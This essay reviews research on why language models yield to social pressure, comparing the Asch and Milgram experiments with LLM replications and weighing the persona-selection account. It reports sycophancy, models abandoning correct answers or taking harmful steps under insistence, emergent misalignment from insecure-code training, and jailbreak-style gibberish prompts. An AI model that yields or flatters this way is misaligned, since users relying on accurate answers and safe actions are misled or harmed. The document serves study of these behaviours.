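# Why Language Models Yield to Social Pressure: Disposition, Training or Imitation of Human Text

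## Pressure experiments on people and on language models

Large language models, the programs behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, take in text and produce more of it. People rely on them for facts, advice and, increasingly, carrying out whole tasks. A model that answers a question correctly will often get it wrong after reading that several others chose a different answer, and a model that declines a harmful step may take it once an authority in the text insists. In both cases the model yields to social pressure, which is anything in its input that pushes it towards an answer or action because of who believes that answer or wants that action. The pressure can come from a majority, an authority, an insistent user or another AI agent.

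Researchers studying how language models respond to social pressure took their vocabulary and much of their method from social psychology. Conformity is moving towards a group's answer after learning what it is. Obedience is carrying out an authority's instruction that one would otherwise refuse. The best-known experiments are Solomon Asch's on conformity, from the 1950s, and Stanley Milgram's on obedience, from the early 1960s. Psychologists still disagree about what those experiments showed about people, and most of their disagreements also arise in some form in research on models.

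### Asch's lines

*Opinions and Social Pressure* (Asch, 1955) describes an experiment in which seven to nine male college students sat in a classroom and compared lines. One card showed a single line and another showed three, and the students took turns saying aloud which of the three matched it. People make mistakes on this easy task less than 1% of the time when they are not under pressure. All but one of the students were confederates whom the experimenter had briefed in advance, and on 12 of the 18 trials the confederates all named the same wrong line. The real subject sat near the end of the row and heard most of their answers before speaking.

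Across 123 subjects, 36.8% of the answers on those 12 trials went along with the majority. About a quarter of the subjects never conformed, a few conformed nearly every time, and individuals tended to continue as they had begun. Because nearly two thirds of the answers were correct, *Manufacturing Pessimism*, a critique of how social psychologists present human nature, objects to the usual retelling of Asch as simply a story of conformity.

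Error rates depended heavily on the size of the majority and on whether anyone else dissented. Subjects erred 3.6% of the time against one opponent, 13.6% against two and 31.8% against three. Asch tested majorities of up to 15, but going beyond three added little. One truthful partner cut errors to a quarter of the rate under a unanimous majority. Even a dissenter who was more wrong than the majority reduced errors to 9%.

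The basic result has held up. Franzen and Mader (2023), in *The power of social influence*, repeated the experiment in Bern with 210 subjects and five confederates per group, and found an error rate of 33%. Paying subjects for correct answers lowered the rate to 25%, so most of the conformity remained even when it cost them money. They also measured intelligence, self-esteem, the need for approval and the Big Five personality traits, but only openness showed a convincing relation to conformity.

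Asch interviewed participants afterwards, and those who had yielded gave different reasons. Some had quickly concluded "I am wrong, they are right." Some did not want to spoil the experimenter's results. Others took their disagreement with the group as a sign of some defect in themselves that they felt they had to hide.

*A Study of Normative and Informational Social Influences upon Individual Judgment* (Deutsch and Gerard, 1955) drew the distinction psychologists still use between informational conformity, which is following others because they may know better, and normative conformity, which is following them to be accepted or to avoid conflict. To separate the two, Deutsch and Gerard put some subjects behind partitions, where they answered by pressing buttons and saw the other answers as lights on a panel controlled by an accomplice. Over 24 trials with wrong lights, these subjects made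 an average of 5.92 errors in the direction of the lights, against 7.08 for subjects who sat face to face with accomplices. Removing face-to-face contact therefore reduced the effect only a little, although some subjects had not understood that they were anonymous. Average errors rose to 12.47 when the most accurate groups were offered theatre tickets, which gave each member a stake in the others' answers, and fell to 1.38 when subjects first wrote down and signed their own answer.

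Deutsch and Gerard concluded that people treat the judgments of others as evidence, much as they might treat an instrument reading that contradicts their eyes. On that view, a subject who yields may be reasoning sensibly from misleading data.

### Milgram's shock generator

In *Behavioral Study of Obedience* (Milgram, 1963), the pressure came from a single experimenter in a grey technician's coat. Milgram recruited 40 men from the New Haven area for what he described as a Yale study of memory. A rigged draw made each man the "teacher" and an accomplice the "learner", whom the experimenter strapped into a chair in the next room. For every wrong answer, the teacher had to press a switch on a shock generator, moving up one switch each time. The 30 switches ran from 15 to 450 volts, with labels from "Slight Shock" to "Danger: Severe Shock" and finally "XXX". The learner received no shocks, but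 he pounded on the wall at 300 volts and again at 315, then made no sound and gave no more answers.

Whenever a teacher balked, the experimenter had four prods to use in a fixed order:

1. "Please continue" or "Please go on."
2. "The experiment requires that you continue."
3. "It is absolutely essential that you continue."
4. "You have no other choice, you must go on."

If the man still refused after the fourth prod, the session ended. Twenty-six of the 40 men, or 65%, pressed the last switch, and nobody stopped before 300 volts. Yale psychology students who read a description of the procedure had predicted that about 1% would press the last switch. Many of the men who pressed it sweated, trembled and stuttered before reaching it.

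One objection applies to both Asch's and Milgram's experiments. In *On the social psychology of the psychological experiment*, Orne (1962) argued that subjects try to work out what the researcher hopes to find, and then help produce it. He called the cues they use "demand characteristics". To show how far a "good subject" will go, he described volunteers who were each given about 2,000 sheets of random digits, with 224 additions to do on each sheet. After five and a half hours the volunteers were still working, and the experimenter gave up. Other volunteers spent hours following written instructions to tear each finished sheet into at least 32 pieces and start on the next. These were informal pilots with three or four people in each group, but they suggest that people will do almost anything they are asked to do in a laboratory. If so, going to 450 volts is weaker evidence about obedience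 elsewhere. Orne thought the effect was strongest when the cues were effective without being obvious, because subjects who saw exactly what the experimenter wanted might tend to do the opposite.

It is disputed whether Milgram's subjects believed the shocks were real. Milgram was sure they did. When asked to rate the pain of the last few shocks on a 14-point scale, they gave an average of 13.42. *Credibility and Incredulity in Milgram's Obedience Experiments* (Perry, Brannigan and colleagues, 2020) revisited an unpublished analysis by Milgram's assistant. In 18 of 23 variations of the experiment, subjects who fully believed they were causing pain gave lower shocks on average than those who had doubts. An earlier study of 91 recorded conversations, summarised in PsyPost's *Unpublished data from Stanley Milgram's experiments casts doubts on his claims* (2019), found that most obedient subjects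 justified continuing by saying they thought the learner was not really being harmed.

Laura Niemi, Edouard Machery and John Doris defend Milgram in Scientific American's *Milgram's Infamous Shock Studies Still Hold Lessons for Confronting Authoritarianism*. In their reanalysis, obedient and disobedient subjects reported very similar levels of belief that the shocks were real, and they ask why anyone would be so distressed by shocks they knew were fake. They also count 20 replications around the world, some only loosely modelled on the original.

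All of this evidence comes from what people told an experimenter afterwards, which may overstate or understate their doubts. A man who has just gone to 450 volts has a reason to say he never believed the shocks were real, while one who saw through the deception has a reason to hide it because, as Orne pointed out, admitting it would spoil his data. Doubt probably explains some of the obedience, but it seems unlikely to explain most of it, given how the men behaved.

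In *Questioning authority*, Haslam, Reicher and Birney accept that the subjects believed the shocks were real but deny that they were obeying orders. They argue that people continued because they identified with the experimenter and thought the science worthwhile, which they call "engaged followership". Their best evidence comes from the prods the experimenter used to urge people to continue. If people were following orders, clearer orders should work better, yet the more a prod resembled an order, the less people complied. The appeal to what "the experiment requires" worked best.

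The newest evidence also counts against that account. *Audio tapes reveal mass rule-breaking in Milgram's obedience experiments* (Petrova, 2026) reports that David Kaposi and David Sumeghy listened to 136 recorded sessions and checked whether teachers followed the whole memory-test procedure, which was to read the question, judge the answer, announce the voltage, give the shock and read out the correct answer. No fully obedient subject did so throughout. On average, they broke the procedure in 48.4% of their shock sequences, compared with 30.6% for subjects who eventually refused, before quitting. Often they read the next question over the learner's screams, so that he could not hear it. *Milgram's subjects were never aligned*, Robbins's commentary on the same paper, reports that this happened in 28.7% of protest sequences for obedient subjects and 9.4% for the others. People devoted to a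 memory experiment should have run it more carefully. Kaposi and Sumeghy suspect coercion, with the experimenter's silence confirming that only the shocks mattered, but they acknowledge that tapes cannot distinguish this from stress or forgetfulness.

The count of 26 out of 40 still holds after sixty years, but the explanation for it does not. A similar experiment on a language model also produces a count without establishing the reason for it.

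### From the laboratory to the prompt

Developers first train a language model to predict the next piece of text in an enormous collection of mostly human writing. This produces a base model, which continues whatever text it receives. Post-training then turns the base model into an assistant model through further training on examples, on preferences between answers and on rewards. The Assistant persona is the character whose replies the assistant model produces in conversation. The user is whoever talks to the assistant. The operator is the business or developer that deploys the model and sets its standing instructions, such as a bank that runs a customer-service bot.

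Researchers adapt Asch's experiment for language models by describing the scene in a prompt. The prompt poses a question with lettered options, reports that the first participant chose B, that the second chose B and so on, and then asks the model for its own answer. Because the peers are scripted, the researcher can change their number, expertise or unanimity by editing a line. A Milgram prompt casts the model as the teacher, describes the learner's protests and supplies a prod each time the model balks. The score is the last switch the model agrees to press. Peers who exist only as reported answers are more like the lights on Deutsch and Gerard's panel than a row of students, and those lights influenced people almost as much as the students did.

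Researchers usually measure conformity by asking a model each question without peers, then repeating the ones it got right with peers present. The conformity rate is the share of these repeated questions on which the model switches to the group's answer. For example, suppose a model answers 80 of 100 questions correctly on its own. With six peers backing a wrong option, it stays correct on 52 of the 80, adopts the peers' option on 24 and makes a different mistake on 4. Its conformity rate is 24/80, or 30%.

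That figure needs a control, because a model's answers can vary between runs. If the model picks the same wrong options on 3 of the 80 questions when the researcher repeats them without peers, then the peers account for about 21 switches, or 26%. The rate also depends on which questions the researcher counts. If the researcher counts all 100, and the model also gives the peers' option on 14 of the 20 it could not answer anyway, the rate rises to 38%, partly because the model did not know those answers. Two studies can therefore report quite different rates for the same behaviour.

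### Five explanations of one changed answer

Much of the dispute about models is over whether they yield because of a disposition or because they imitate human text. A disposition is a stable tendency to act in a certain way under certain conditions, including in situations nobody has tested yet. Glass, for example, is fragile even if nobody has dropped it. Milgram used the word when he attributed his subjects' distress to a conflict between a disposition not to harm people and a tendency to obey legitimate authorities. A language model imitates when it produces what a person in the described situation would probably write, because human text follows that pattern, much as a novelist can write a coward's lines without being a coward. The two may look identical in a single transcript, but a disposition to yield should also appear in ordinary use, where imitation of an experimental subject might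 not.

Suppose a model, asked alone, says that the capital of Australia is Canberra, but says Sydney after six scripted peers give that answer. One explanation is that the model is imitating a human research participant, because its training text contains many accounts of people yielding in situations like this. A second is that the Assistant persona is a character with its own traits, including agreeableness, and the model behaved in character. A third is that post-training rewarded deference. Many researchers blame the same process for sycophancy (agreeing with or flattering a user at the expense of accuracy or good advice). A fourth is that the model has learned a context-dependent policy, a rule that maps features of the situation such as source, stakes, audience and uncertainty to behaviour, and that six agreeing sources were enough to change its answer. A fifth is that "Sydney" had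 just appeared six times and repetition makes a word more likely to come next, even when no peers are involved.

Each explanation leads to different expectations about what the model will do next.

| Explanation | What should happen next |
|---|---|
| Acting out a research participant | Yielding follows the published human pattern and fades when the scene stops looking like an experiment. |
| A character with its own traits | The same persona yields to a similar degree across topics and settings, and a different persona yields differently. |
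| Deference learned in training | The base model yields less than the assistant built from it, and different rewards change the rate. |
| Context-dependent policy | The model yields more to experts and on hard questions, and less to sources with a poor record or when an error would be costly. |
| Sensitivity to repeated text | Six mentions of "Sydney" in a list with no speakers work about as well as six peers. |

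The explanations make overlapping predictions, so a single experiment is hard to interpret. More yielding on hard questions fits a context-dependent policy, but it also fits the acting-out explanation, because people conform more when they are unsure. Deutsch and Gerard, for example, found more errors when subjects had to judge the lines from memory. Varying the size of the majority distinguishes the explanations better. In Asch's data, the effect of the majority levelled off at about three opponents. A model that copies human participants should show the same pattern, but if yielding comes from mere repetition, there is no particular reason for it to level off at three.

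## The view that the model acts out a human research participant

The text used to train language models includes many descriptions of Asch's and Milgram's experiments, in textbooks, articles and arguments about what they proved. It also includes a vast amount of ordinary writing about people who gave in to a group or followed orders. On the participant view, this is enough to explain why models yield. A prompt that gives a question and a unanimous series of wrong answers describes a human situation, and the model continues it with what a person in that situation would probably do, which is sometimes to go along with the group.

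Many researchers hope that something like this is true, because models would then be cheap substitutes for human subjects. *Six Fallacies in Substituting Large Language Models for Human Participants* (2024) lists names for these substitutes, such as "silicon samples" and "synthetic AI participants". Companies already sell them for market research, according to *Large Language Models as Psychological Simulators* (2025). *Can Large Language Models Replace Human Subjects?* (Cui, Li and Zhou, 2024) reran 156 published psychology and management experiments on three models. GPT-4 reproduced 73% to 81% of main effects (the difference that a single factor makes) and 46% to 63% of interactions (where one factor changes the effect of another), according to the summary in *Evaluating LLMs as Human Surrogates in Controlled Experiments* (2026). The effects were often larger than in people, and some appeared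 where the original study had found none.

So models often answer as people did, but that could happen in several ways.

### Recall, script and simulation

The participant view has three versions. On the recall version, the model reproduces a result reported in its training text, that about a third of the answers in Asch's experiment conformed. On the script version, the model recognises the type of experiment and does what subjects in such experiments are supposed to do, even when the materials are new to it. On the simulation version, the model does what a particular kind of person would do in the participant's position. It would not need to recognise the experiment, and its behaviour should vary with the kind of person it simulates.

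Recall is hard to rule out because the training data may contain the experiment and its known results, a problem called contamination. *Machine Psychology* (2023) criticises many studies for giving models the original wording of published tests. *Large Language Models* (2024), a framework for using models in economics, concludes that the key question is whether models can predict behaviour in entirely new experimental designs.

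Bose (2026), in *Recognition, Simulation, and Refusal*, tried to separate recall from the other versions by pairing textbook experiments with invented counterparts, such as strings of glyphs in place of Asch's lines. In one set of runs, the prompt named the experiment and described the model as warm, cooperative and keen on group harmony. Llama 3.3 70B conformed on 46.2% of trials with lines but only 3.8% with glyphs, as expected if it was recalling the experiment. OpenAI's gpt-oss-120B went from 96.7% to 85.8%, so most of its conformity carried over to unfamiliar material. The comparison is rough, because the Llama models also made more mistakes on the glyphs when they answered alone.

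A second experiment in the same paper gives clearer evidence against recall. People tend to choose a safe option when the outcomes are described as lives saved, and to gamble when the same outcomes are described as deaths. In people, the rate of choosing the safe option differs by about 0.50 between the two descriptions. For gpt-oss-120B, in runs that named the experiment, the difference was 0.62 on the textbook disease problem and 0.79 on an invented one. A model repeating a published figure should have shown the larger effect on the textbook problem. Bose used only one scenario of each kind, but the result fits a model following a general script about what framing experiments show.

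### Simulated subjects at the shock generator

*Using Large Language Models to Simulate Multiple Humans* (Aher, Arriaga and Kalai, 2023) reports an early test of the simulation version. Its "Turing experiment" tests whether a model can reproduce the results of a whole sample of people, rather than pass for one person as in Alan Turing's imitation game. A program writes the record of a study, varying the participant's name, and the model fills in what the participant did. Ideally the training data would contain no results from the study being simulated, but the researchers admitted that this is hard to ensure with models trained on so much text.

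For Milgram's experiment, they created 100 participants by combining "Mr" or "Ms" with 50 common surnames. The record described the Yale laboratory, the draw for roles and the shock generator. At each step, the model continued a line that began with the participant's name, for example by writing that Mr Lopez gave the shock and moved on. The program then prompted the model to judge whether this counted as a shock and whether the participant had quit. After a refusal, it added Milgram's four prods in order.

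Seventy-five of the 100 simulated participants continued to the end, compared with 26 of Milgram's 40 men. With so few men in the original, a gap of ten percentage points could easily be due to chance. The timing of refusals also matched fairly well, since 23 of the 25 simulated participants who stopped did so after the 300-volt step.

To check whether the model was recalling Milgram's experiment, Aher and colleagues invented a study of drowsy driving in which the participant presses a button to submerge the driver in water. Again 75 participants continued to the end and 25 stopped, many of them after the driver had pulled over and begun honking. Word-for-word recall cannot explain this result, but a script could, because the new scenario keeps the structure of Milgram's, as the researchers acknowledged. One of the shock transcripts may also reflect a script. At 210 volts the model mentioned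 "the learner's screams of pain", although the researchers' text never mentions screams, and it mentioned them again just after that text had stated that the learner was making no audible noise. The screams may come from other accounts of the experiment, though any story about electric shocks might include them.

These Milgram results are dated, since they come from a single model, text-davinci-002, which OpenAI released before ChatGPT. *Assessing Social Alignment* (Zakazov, Boronski and colleagues, 2024) adapted the procedure for newer models. DeepSeek-V3 stayed close to the human pattern, while GPT-4o and Llama 3.3 70B began to withdraw early. Aher and colleagues had already found that newer models differed from people on another task, which asked for the melting point of aluminium. Human subjects gave a median of 240°C, with answers spread over hundreds of degrees, while most participants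 simulated by the newer models gave the correct figure, 660°C. The researchers suspected that post-training caused this difference.

### Twelve experiments and four kinds of participant

In the most detailed recent test, *HumanStudy-Bench*, Liu, Shang and colleagues (2026) rebuilt 12 published studies and ran them on ten models, most of them small or fast versions. The suite has over 6,000 trials and covers biases in judgement, bargaining games and social psychology. It includes neither Milgram's experiment nor Asch's line-judgement experiment (its Asch study, from 1946, is about first impressions of personality), so it tests how well models stand in for participants in general and provides little direct evidence about social pressure.

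The researchers changed only what the prompt said about who was answering. They ran each study's original statistical analysis on the models' answers and calculated two scores.

The first score measures agreement on whether an effect exists. It converts each set of results into a probability that the effect is real, starting from even odds. If that probability is *h* for the human data and *m* for the model's, the score is *hm* + (1 − *h*)(1 − *m*), the chance that both support the same conclusion. If the human effect is practically certain and the model's data give a probability of 0.13, the score is 0.13. When the human evidence is evenly balanced, the score is 0.5 regardless of the model's data. The full version also penalises effects in the wrong direction.

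The second score measures agreement on the size of effects. It multiplies a correlation, which shows whether effects that are large in people are also large in the model, by a factor that falls when the model's effects are too big, too small or too spread out overall. A perfect match scores 1. A model whose effects were all ten times too large would have a perfect correlation but a low score.

Averaged over the ten models, the role instructions changed the first score as follows.

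| Participant design | What the prompt adds | Average agreement on whether effects exist | Models scoring higher than with no role |
|---|---|---|---|
| No role | Nothing | 0.382 | – |
| Role only | The model is a human participant in a psychology experiment | 0.373 | 4 of 10 |
| Profile | Role, plus age, gender and education | 0.415 | 9 of 10 |
| Life story | Role, plus a short invented biography | 0.418 | 8 of 10 |

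Telling a model that it was a human participant made no reliable difference, and two of the four apparent gains were about 0.001 or less. A demographic profile helped a little, but the average gain was barely statistically significant (p = 0.049). The life story added almost nothing on average, helping some models and hurting others.

The best result, from Gemini 3 Flash with a profile, was 0.531, while a faithful copy would have scored close to 1. This is much weaker than the replication rates Cui and colleagues reported, although the two projects used different experiments and scoring. For effect size, the best score was 0.265, from Claude Haiku 4.5 in the role-only design, while Liu and colleagues estimated that an ideal human replication would reach about 0.93. Claude's effects were roughly the right size overall, but they were often large where people's were small, and vice versa.

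Liu and colleagues also checked whether recognising an experiment helped a model reproduce it. In one study, people call a harmful side effect intentional more often than a helpful one. DeepSeek V3.2 identified this study in every run and gpt-oss-120B in only 5% of runs, yet both reproduced the result almost perfectly. Both models usually identified the other study, a well-known trust game, but reproduced it badly. Rewording the materials of the two studies lowered agreement by no more than about five percentage points. These results are some evidence against the recall and script versions, which both assume that the model has seen the experiment or others like it. But the check covered only two studies, and a model could have learned a pattern of answers without being able to name its source.

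### Testing the predictions

If models yield because they are simulating human participants, social pressure should affect them about as much as it affects people, and the factors that change human behaviour should change theirs. Models should also yield more when the prompt tells them to be a participant.

Models often get the size of human effects wrong. In Bose's experiments, gpt-oss-120B never conformed on the Asch task when the prompt left the experiment unnamed, but it conformed on 83% of trials when the prompt named it, more than twice the human rate. Pilli and Nallur (2026), in *Emulating Aggregate Human Choice Behavior and Biases with GPT Conversational Agents*, compared models with 1,100 people on three choices, each testing whether people prefer an option more when they already have it. They measured the preference with Cohen's *h*, which runs from 0 to about 3.14 (everyone picks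 the option in one condition and nobody in the other). For a choice between two college jobs, people scored 0.46 after a simple conversation and GPT-4.1 scored 2.78. The model did match people on where the bias appeared, showing it in the two scenarios where they did and not in the third, unless the prompt told it to be biased.

Moderators, the factors that strengthen or weaken an effect, are a harder test of this view because they are less famous than the headline results. Zakazov and colleagues gave their simulated teachers different personalities in the Milgram procedure. An earlier human study had found that people who were more agreeable or more conscientious gave stronger shocks. In the models, conscientiousness made no significant difference to when the teacher quit, and agreeableness had the opposite effect. GPT-4o's most agreeable teachers quit after about six steps on average, and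 its least agreeable after about 34. Zakazov and colleagues suggest that agreeableness acted as a measure of how good or evil the teacher was. The models seem to have portrayed agreeable teachers like agreeable characters in stories, who are usually kind to the victim, whereas an agreeable person in a laboratory may go along with the experimenter.

Other moderators also tend to affect models differently from people. *UnexpectedParrots* (2026) describes a test in which only one model reproduced the expected finding that framing affects economists less than laypeople. In Pilli and Nallur's budget scenario, a mentally demanding conversation beforehand left people's bias almost unchanged (0.78 without it, 0.79 with it), but GPT-4.1's fell from 1.50 to 0.89. Bose also tested whether an unsolicited favour makes a model more willing to grant a later request. With or without the favour, models described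 as agreeable always complied and those described as disagreeable almost never did.

The prediction about role instructions fails in its simplest form, since the role-only prompt did not bring the models in *HumanStudy-Bench* closer to people. Pilli and Nallur compared "a participant in a research study" with a prompt that specified a human participant and asked for natural answers. The second prompt shrank GPT-4.1's bias in the budget scenario and left it unchanged for the college jobs. A third prompt told the model to be highly susceptible to cognitive biases, and GPT-4.1 then showed a large bias (2.77) even in an investment scenario where people had shown almost none (0.08). Models can evidently act out a biased person when the prompt describes one, but that is closer to following a description than to working out how people behave.

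Repeated runs of one model also tend to vary much less than people do, which Bose calls "population collapse". Asch's sample included both steady resisters and habitual conformers, and a simulation of his experiment should too. Population collapse spoiled an attempt to repeat a study of the false consensus effect, people's tendency to overestimate how many others share their choices. The model estimated that modest majorities would agree with it, as a person might, but almost all of its runs made the same choice. It therefore appeared to underestimate agreement, by between 3.8 and 18.5 percentage points.

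*HumanStudy-Bench* found a different kind of polarisation. Its models tended either to reproduce the result of a given statistical test closely or to miss it almost completely. Because these scores are for whole tests, they do not show that individual answers clustered at the extremes. Liu and colleagues nevertheless suspect that the models were producing the answers expected of a participant, without the variation found among real participants.

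Kang (2026), in *User Simulation via Language Models*, defends simulation by arguing that researchers have been using the wrong models. A base model learns from the writing of hundreds of millions of people, and post-training then suppresses much of the variety in what it learned. On this account, many of the reported failures of simulation come from telling an assistant model to play a person. Kang instead had base models write life stories and then answer survey questions as the people in them. The models' answers matched Pew Research Center survey responses more closely than those from earlier persona methods. This is a good defence of models as research tools, but it weakens the participant view as an explanation of why assistants yield. If post-training makes assistants poor simulators of people, they are less likely to be simulating people when they yield to pressure.

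### Nobody asked the assistant to take part

The main objection is that a deployed assistant has not been told to play a research participant. A user who insists that a correct answer is wrong mentions no study, and the assistant's standing instructions usually describe a helpful AI. Some assistants refuse the role even when asked to play it. Zakazov and colleagues dropped Claude 3.7 Sonnet from their Milgram runs because it kept apologising that it could not pretend. Some conformity experiments also avoid human roles. *LLMs Trust Their Own* (2026) truthfully describes the model as an AI assistant to avoid role-playing, though its prompt still says that the assistant is taking part in a group study.

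Defenders of this view can reply that a model does not need to be assigned a role to take one on. A base model given half a courtroom scene will continue it without being told that it is a lawyer, and a list of unanimous wrong answers may suggest the role of research participant just as strongly. The *HumanStudy-Bench* results are compatible with this reply, since models with no assigned role did about as well as models told to be human participants. But the results are equally compatible with the models not acting as participants in either case, which would also explain why the instruction made little difference.

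The reply works best for the simulation version. The recall and script versions both need a situation that resembles a known experiment, and an ordinary argument about a tax form or a line of code bears very little resemblance to one. Under the simulation version, the model can draw on all the ordinary writing in which someone gives in to a colleague or a customer. But an assistant that yields in this way is imitating an ordinary person under pressure rather than a research participant in particular, and proponents of the view still have to explain why post-training would leave that person's habits in place.

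## The view that the Assistant is a character with dispositions of its own

Human habits could survive post-training if post-training works by choosing a character for the model to imitate. On this "persona view", a model first learns to imitate many people. Post-training then selects one character, the Assistant, which the model plays in almost every conversation. If the people this character resembles are obliging, the character will be obliging too, and will tend to give way when users push back. Imitation and disposition are then compatible explanations, because the model imitates a character that is disposed to yield.

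### Working out who is writing

Predicting text well requires some idea of who wrote it. Andreas (2022), in *Language Models as Agent Models*, illustrated this with an invented encyclopedia. A third of its authors believed one set of statements, a third believed another set, and the rest believed both, even where they conflicted. Each article had one author, who was not named in the data. Andreas trained a small network on 10,000 of these articles and had it write new ones, which divided almost evenly among the three types of author. A simple classifier could identify the type of author with 98% accuracy from the network's internal state halfway through an article. When Andreas set that state to the average for the first type, the network wrote as that type 89% of the time.

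It makes little sense to ask what this network as a whole believed, since its articles contradicted one another, but an individual article could still express consistent beliefs. Similarly, on this account, a question about whether a chatbot believes that Canberra is the capital of Australia is about the character it is currently producing.

In *Role-Play with Large Language Models*, Shanahan, McDonell and Reynolds (2023) described a chatbot as playing whatever character its instructions and the conversation so far suggest. Drawing on the pseudonymous writer janus, who had described language models as simulators in 2022, they added that the model never commits to a single character but keeps open all those that fit. They compared this to a game of twenty questions. A person thinks of an object and sticks to it, but a chatbot that has agreed to think of one has not chosen anything. If the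 user regenerates its final answer, it may name a different object that fits all its earlier replies equally well. Shanahan and colleagues concluded that a chatbot is "role-play all the way down", with no authentic voice underneath.

That seems to rule out a stable disposition to yield. But Shanahan and colleagues were mainly describing base models, and the persona view depends on how post-training changes the range of characters.

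### The persona selection model

Marks, Lindsey and Olah (2026), in *The Persona Selection Model*, gave the idea a name and a fuller statement, while claiming no originality for it. They work at Anthropic, the company that makes Claude. A forum version of their post, *the persona selection model*, sets out the account in four steps:

1. Learning to predict text gives a model a range of possible characters, including many possible versions of the Assistant, some helpful and others rude or manipulative.
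2. Each post-training example acts as evidence about the Assistant. Versions that would have given the rewarded reply become more probable, and the others become less probable.
3. The result is still a range of versions, so chance and the content of the conversation affect which one replies.
4. To predict what the system will do, one should ask what the Assistant would do.

The second step resembles Bayes' rule, the standard formula for updating probabilities on evidence. Suppose a model gives equal weight to two versions of the Assistant, an obliging one that concedes to mistaken users 60% of the time and a candid one that concedes 10% of the time. Post-training then rewards one concession. The weight on the obliging version rises to (0.5 × 0.6) / (0.5 × 0.6 + 0.5 × 0.1), or about 86%, and the chance of conceding in the next conversation rises from 35% to about 53%. Even if the training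 example concerned a recipe, the Assistant will now concede more often about tax law too, because its character has changed. Real post-training follows this rule only roughly, and Marks and colleagues think the evidence doesn't support a strict version of the comparison.

Marks and colleagues cite evidence that narrow training can have broad effects. Models trained to write insecure code that users did not ask for sometimes express a desire to harm people. A model trained to use archaic names for birds may answer other questions as if it were the 19th century, stating for example that the United States has 38 states. Marks and colleagues explain that a person who slips vulnerabilities into someone's code is more likely to be malicious, so the training makes a malicious Assistant more probable. If the user in the training examples asks for insecure code, writing it is not a sign of malice,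 and the broader change does not appear.

A commenter on the forum version objected that this explanation would have fitted the opposite result too. Most people who write insecure code are careless rather than malicious, so a model that stayed benign would also have seemed to confirm the theory. One of the authors replied that the training examples look deliberate, and that the relevant comparison is with the same model before training. The commenter conceded that the bird names were harder to dismiss. Still, the result seems to have been easier to explain than to predict. According to Understanding AI's *The many masks LLMs wear*, Owain Evans, whose group discovered the insecure-code effect, surveyed AI safety researchers a week before publishing it, and few if any foresaw it.

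Other evidence comes from odd behaviour that post-training is unlikely to have rewarded. A Claude model running a vending-machine business told a customer that it would deliver products in person, wearing a navy blazer and a red tie. When researchers gave Claude Opus 4 the beginning of a thought about its secret goal, it wrote that the goal was making paperclips, a stock example from stories about AI takeover. In both cases the model seems to have filled in details about the Assistant from characters in its training text.

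Studies of models' internal activity give more direct evidence about yielding. Researchers have found patterns of activity that respond to sycophantic people in ordinary text, and strengthening those patterns makes the Assistant sycophantic. They have also found an "Assistant Axis", a direction in a model's internal activity that tracks how much its current character resembles the Assistant. The axis already exists in base models, where it seems to represent helpful, professional people. Similarly, *Whether, Not Which* (2026) reports that researchers could read emotions from the internal states of base models as accurately as from those of assistant models. Marks and colleagues warn that patterns inherited from human text may be the easiest to find, which would make the evidence look stronger than it is.

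Marks and colleagues also discuss evidence that seems to contradict their account. Models make mistakes that people rarely make, such as stating that 9.11 is greater than 9.9, and strings of near-gibberish can make them comply with harmful requests. Asked whether 3 + 5 = 8, Claude Haiku 4.5 reasoned that it was, answered that it was not, then reversed itself and apologised. Marks and colleagues attribute this kind of behaviour to the model's limited ability to portray the character, just as a novelist who does not know the boiling point of water will write a chemist who gets it wrong. This is plausible, but it makes the theory harder to refute, because any behaviour that seems out of character could be a poor portrayal. The arithmetic example is also a warning for pressure experiments, because the model changed its answer and apologised, as it might have done after a user's complaint, even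 though nobody had pushed back.

### Whether a simulated trait is a real disposition

A deployed model plays the Assistant in conversation after conversation, including on subjects its developers never anticipated. If the Assistant reliably yields under pressure in all of them, the system has a disposition to yield, whether or not anything behind the character wants approval. This limits the comparison with a novelist who writes a coward's lines, since the novelist eventually stops writing the coward.

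Shanahan and colleagues accept the practical side of this argument. They write that once a chatbot can send emails, the distinction between role-playing an agent and being one begins to look "a little moot". If an assistant pays a fraudulent invoice because the sender insisted, the money is lost whether or not the assistant was playing a part.

The argument requires the Assistant to behave consistently. *Where is the Mind?* (2026), a philosophical paper about which part of a language model could have a mind, discusses the objection that these systems behave too inconsistently for anyone to attribute coherent mental states to them. It also points out that developers design the Assistant to be a stable character. *The Assistant as a Privileged Persona* (2026) adds that the Assistant is distinctive in a model's internal activity as well as in its behaviour, and suggests that if a model has a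 self, it is this character. A disposition to yield requires less than a self, but it must still appear in the situations where it would be expected.

### How an obliging character should respond to pressure

If the Assistant resembles an obliging person, it should yield in ordinary conversations as well as in experiments, especially over matters of taste, uncertain facts and complaints from upset customers. It should be firmer when giving way would hurt someone. The simulated Milgram teachers that Zakazov and colleagues studied fit this pattern, since the most agreeable teachers simulated by GPT-4o were the first to stop giving shocks.

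The persona view would be less plausible if yielding disappeared whenever a scene stopped looking like an experiment, or if the same model yielded equally often when playing characters with opposite temperaments. It would also be less plausible if the Assistant yielded on one topic but not another for no reason that would make sense in a person, or if training gave it a new character without changing how it responds to pressure.

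Shah, Mishra and Silpasuwanchai (2026), in *Too Nice to Tell the Truth*, tested whether models agree with users more when they play more agreeable characters. They wrote 275 short character descriptions, ranging from confrontational critics to accommodating mediators, and had each of 13 small models rate the characters' agreeableness on a 40-item questionnaire. The models then played each character in response to 4,950 prompts in which a user gave an opinion and invited agreement. In nine models, the more agreeable characters agreed with users more, with a correlation as high as 0.87 in Llama 3.1 8B. The correlation was negative (−0.48) in GPT-OSS 20B, the largest model tested, and weak or absent in the other three.

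This reasonably supports the idea that a character's traits affect how readily it goes along with a user, although agreeing with an opinion is different from abandoning a correct answer. But the default assistant fits the pattern less well. In the same nine models, the characters agreed less on average than the assistant did with no character assigned. On a scale from 0 (always disagrees) to 1 (always agrees), Llama 3.1 8B scored 0.36 as an assistant and averaged only 0.05 across the characters, 99.3% of whom scored below the assistant. Since some of those characters were very agreeable, agreeableness alone cannot explain why the assistant agreed so often. The Assistant may be an unusually deferential character, perhaps because of training on human preferences, or its agreement may have little to do with character.

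### Training models on first-person reactions

A stronger test is to train a trait into a model and see what else changes. Wu, Li and colleagues (2026) did this in *Training language models on first-person reactions can instil the beliefs behind them*, using ten openly downloadable models of 1.7 to 70 billion parameters. They started from Aaron Beck's theory, the basis of cognitive behavioural therapy, that a single belief people hold about themselves can shape how they cope, what they notice and how they explain events.

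The researchers chose three negative beliefs (being worthless, unlovable or incapable) and their opposites. For each belief, they had GPT-4o write roughly 343 brief first-person reactions to everyday situations, such as a late bus, and trained a separate version of each model on them. The reactions rarely named the belief. If training teaches only their wording, little else should change, but if it teaches something like a character, that character's other traits should appear too.

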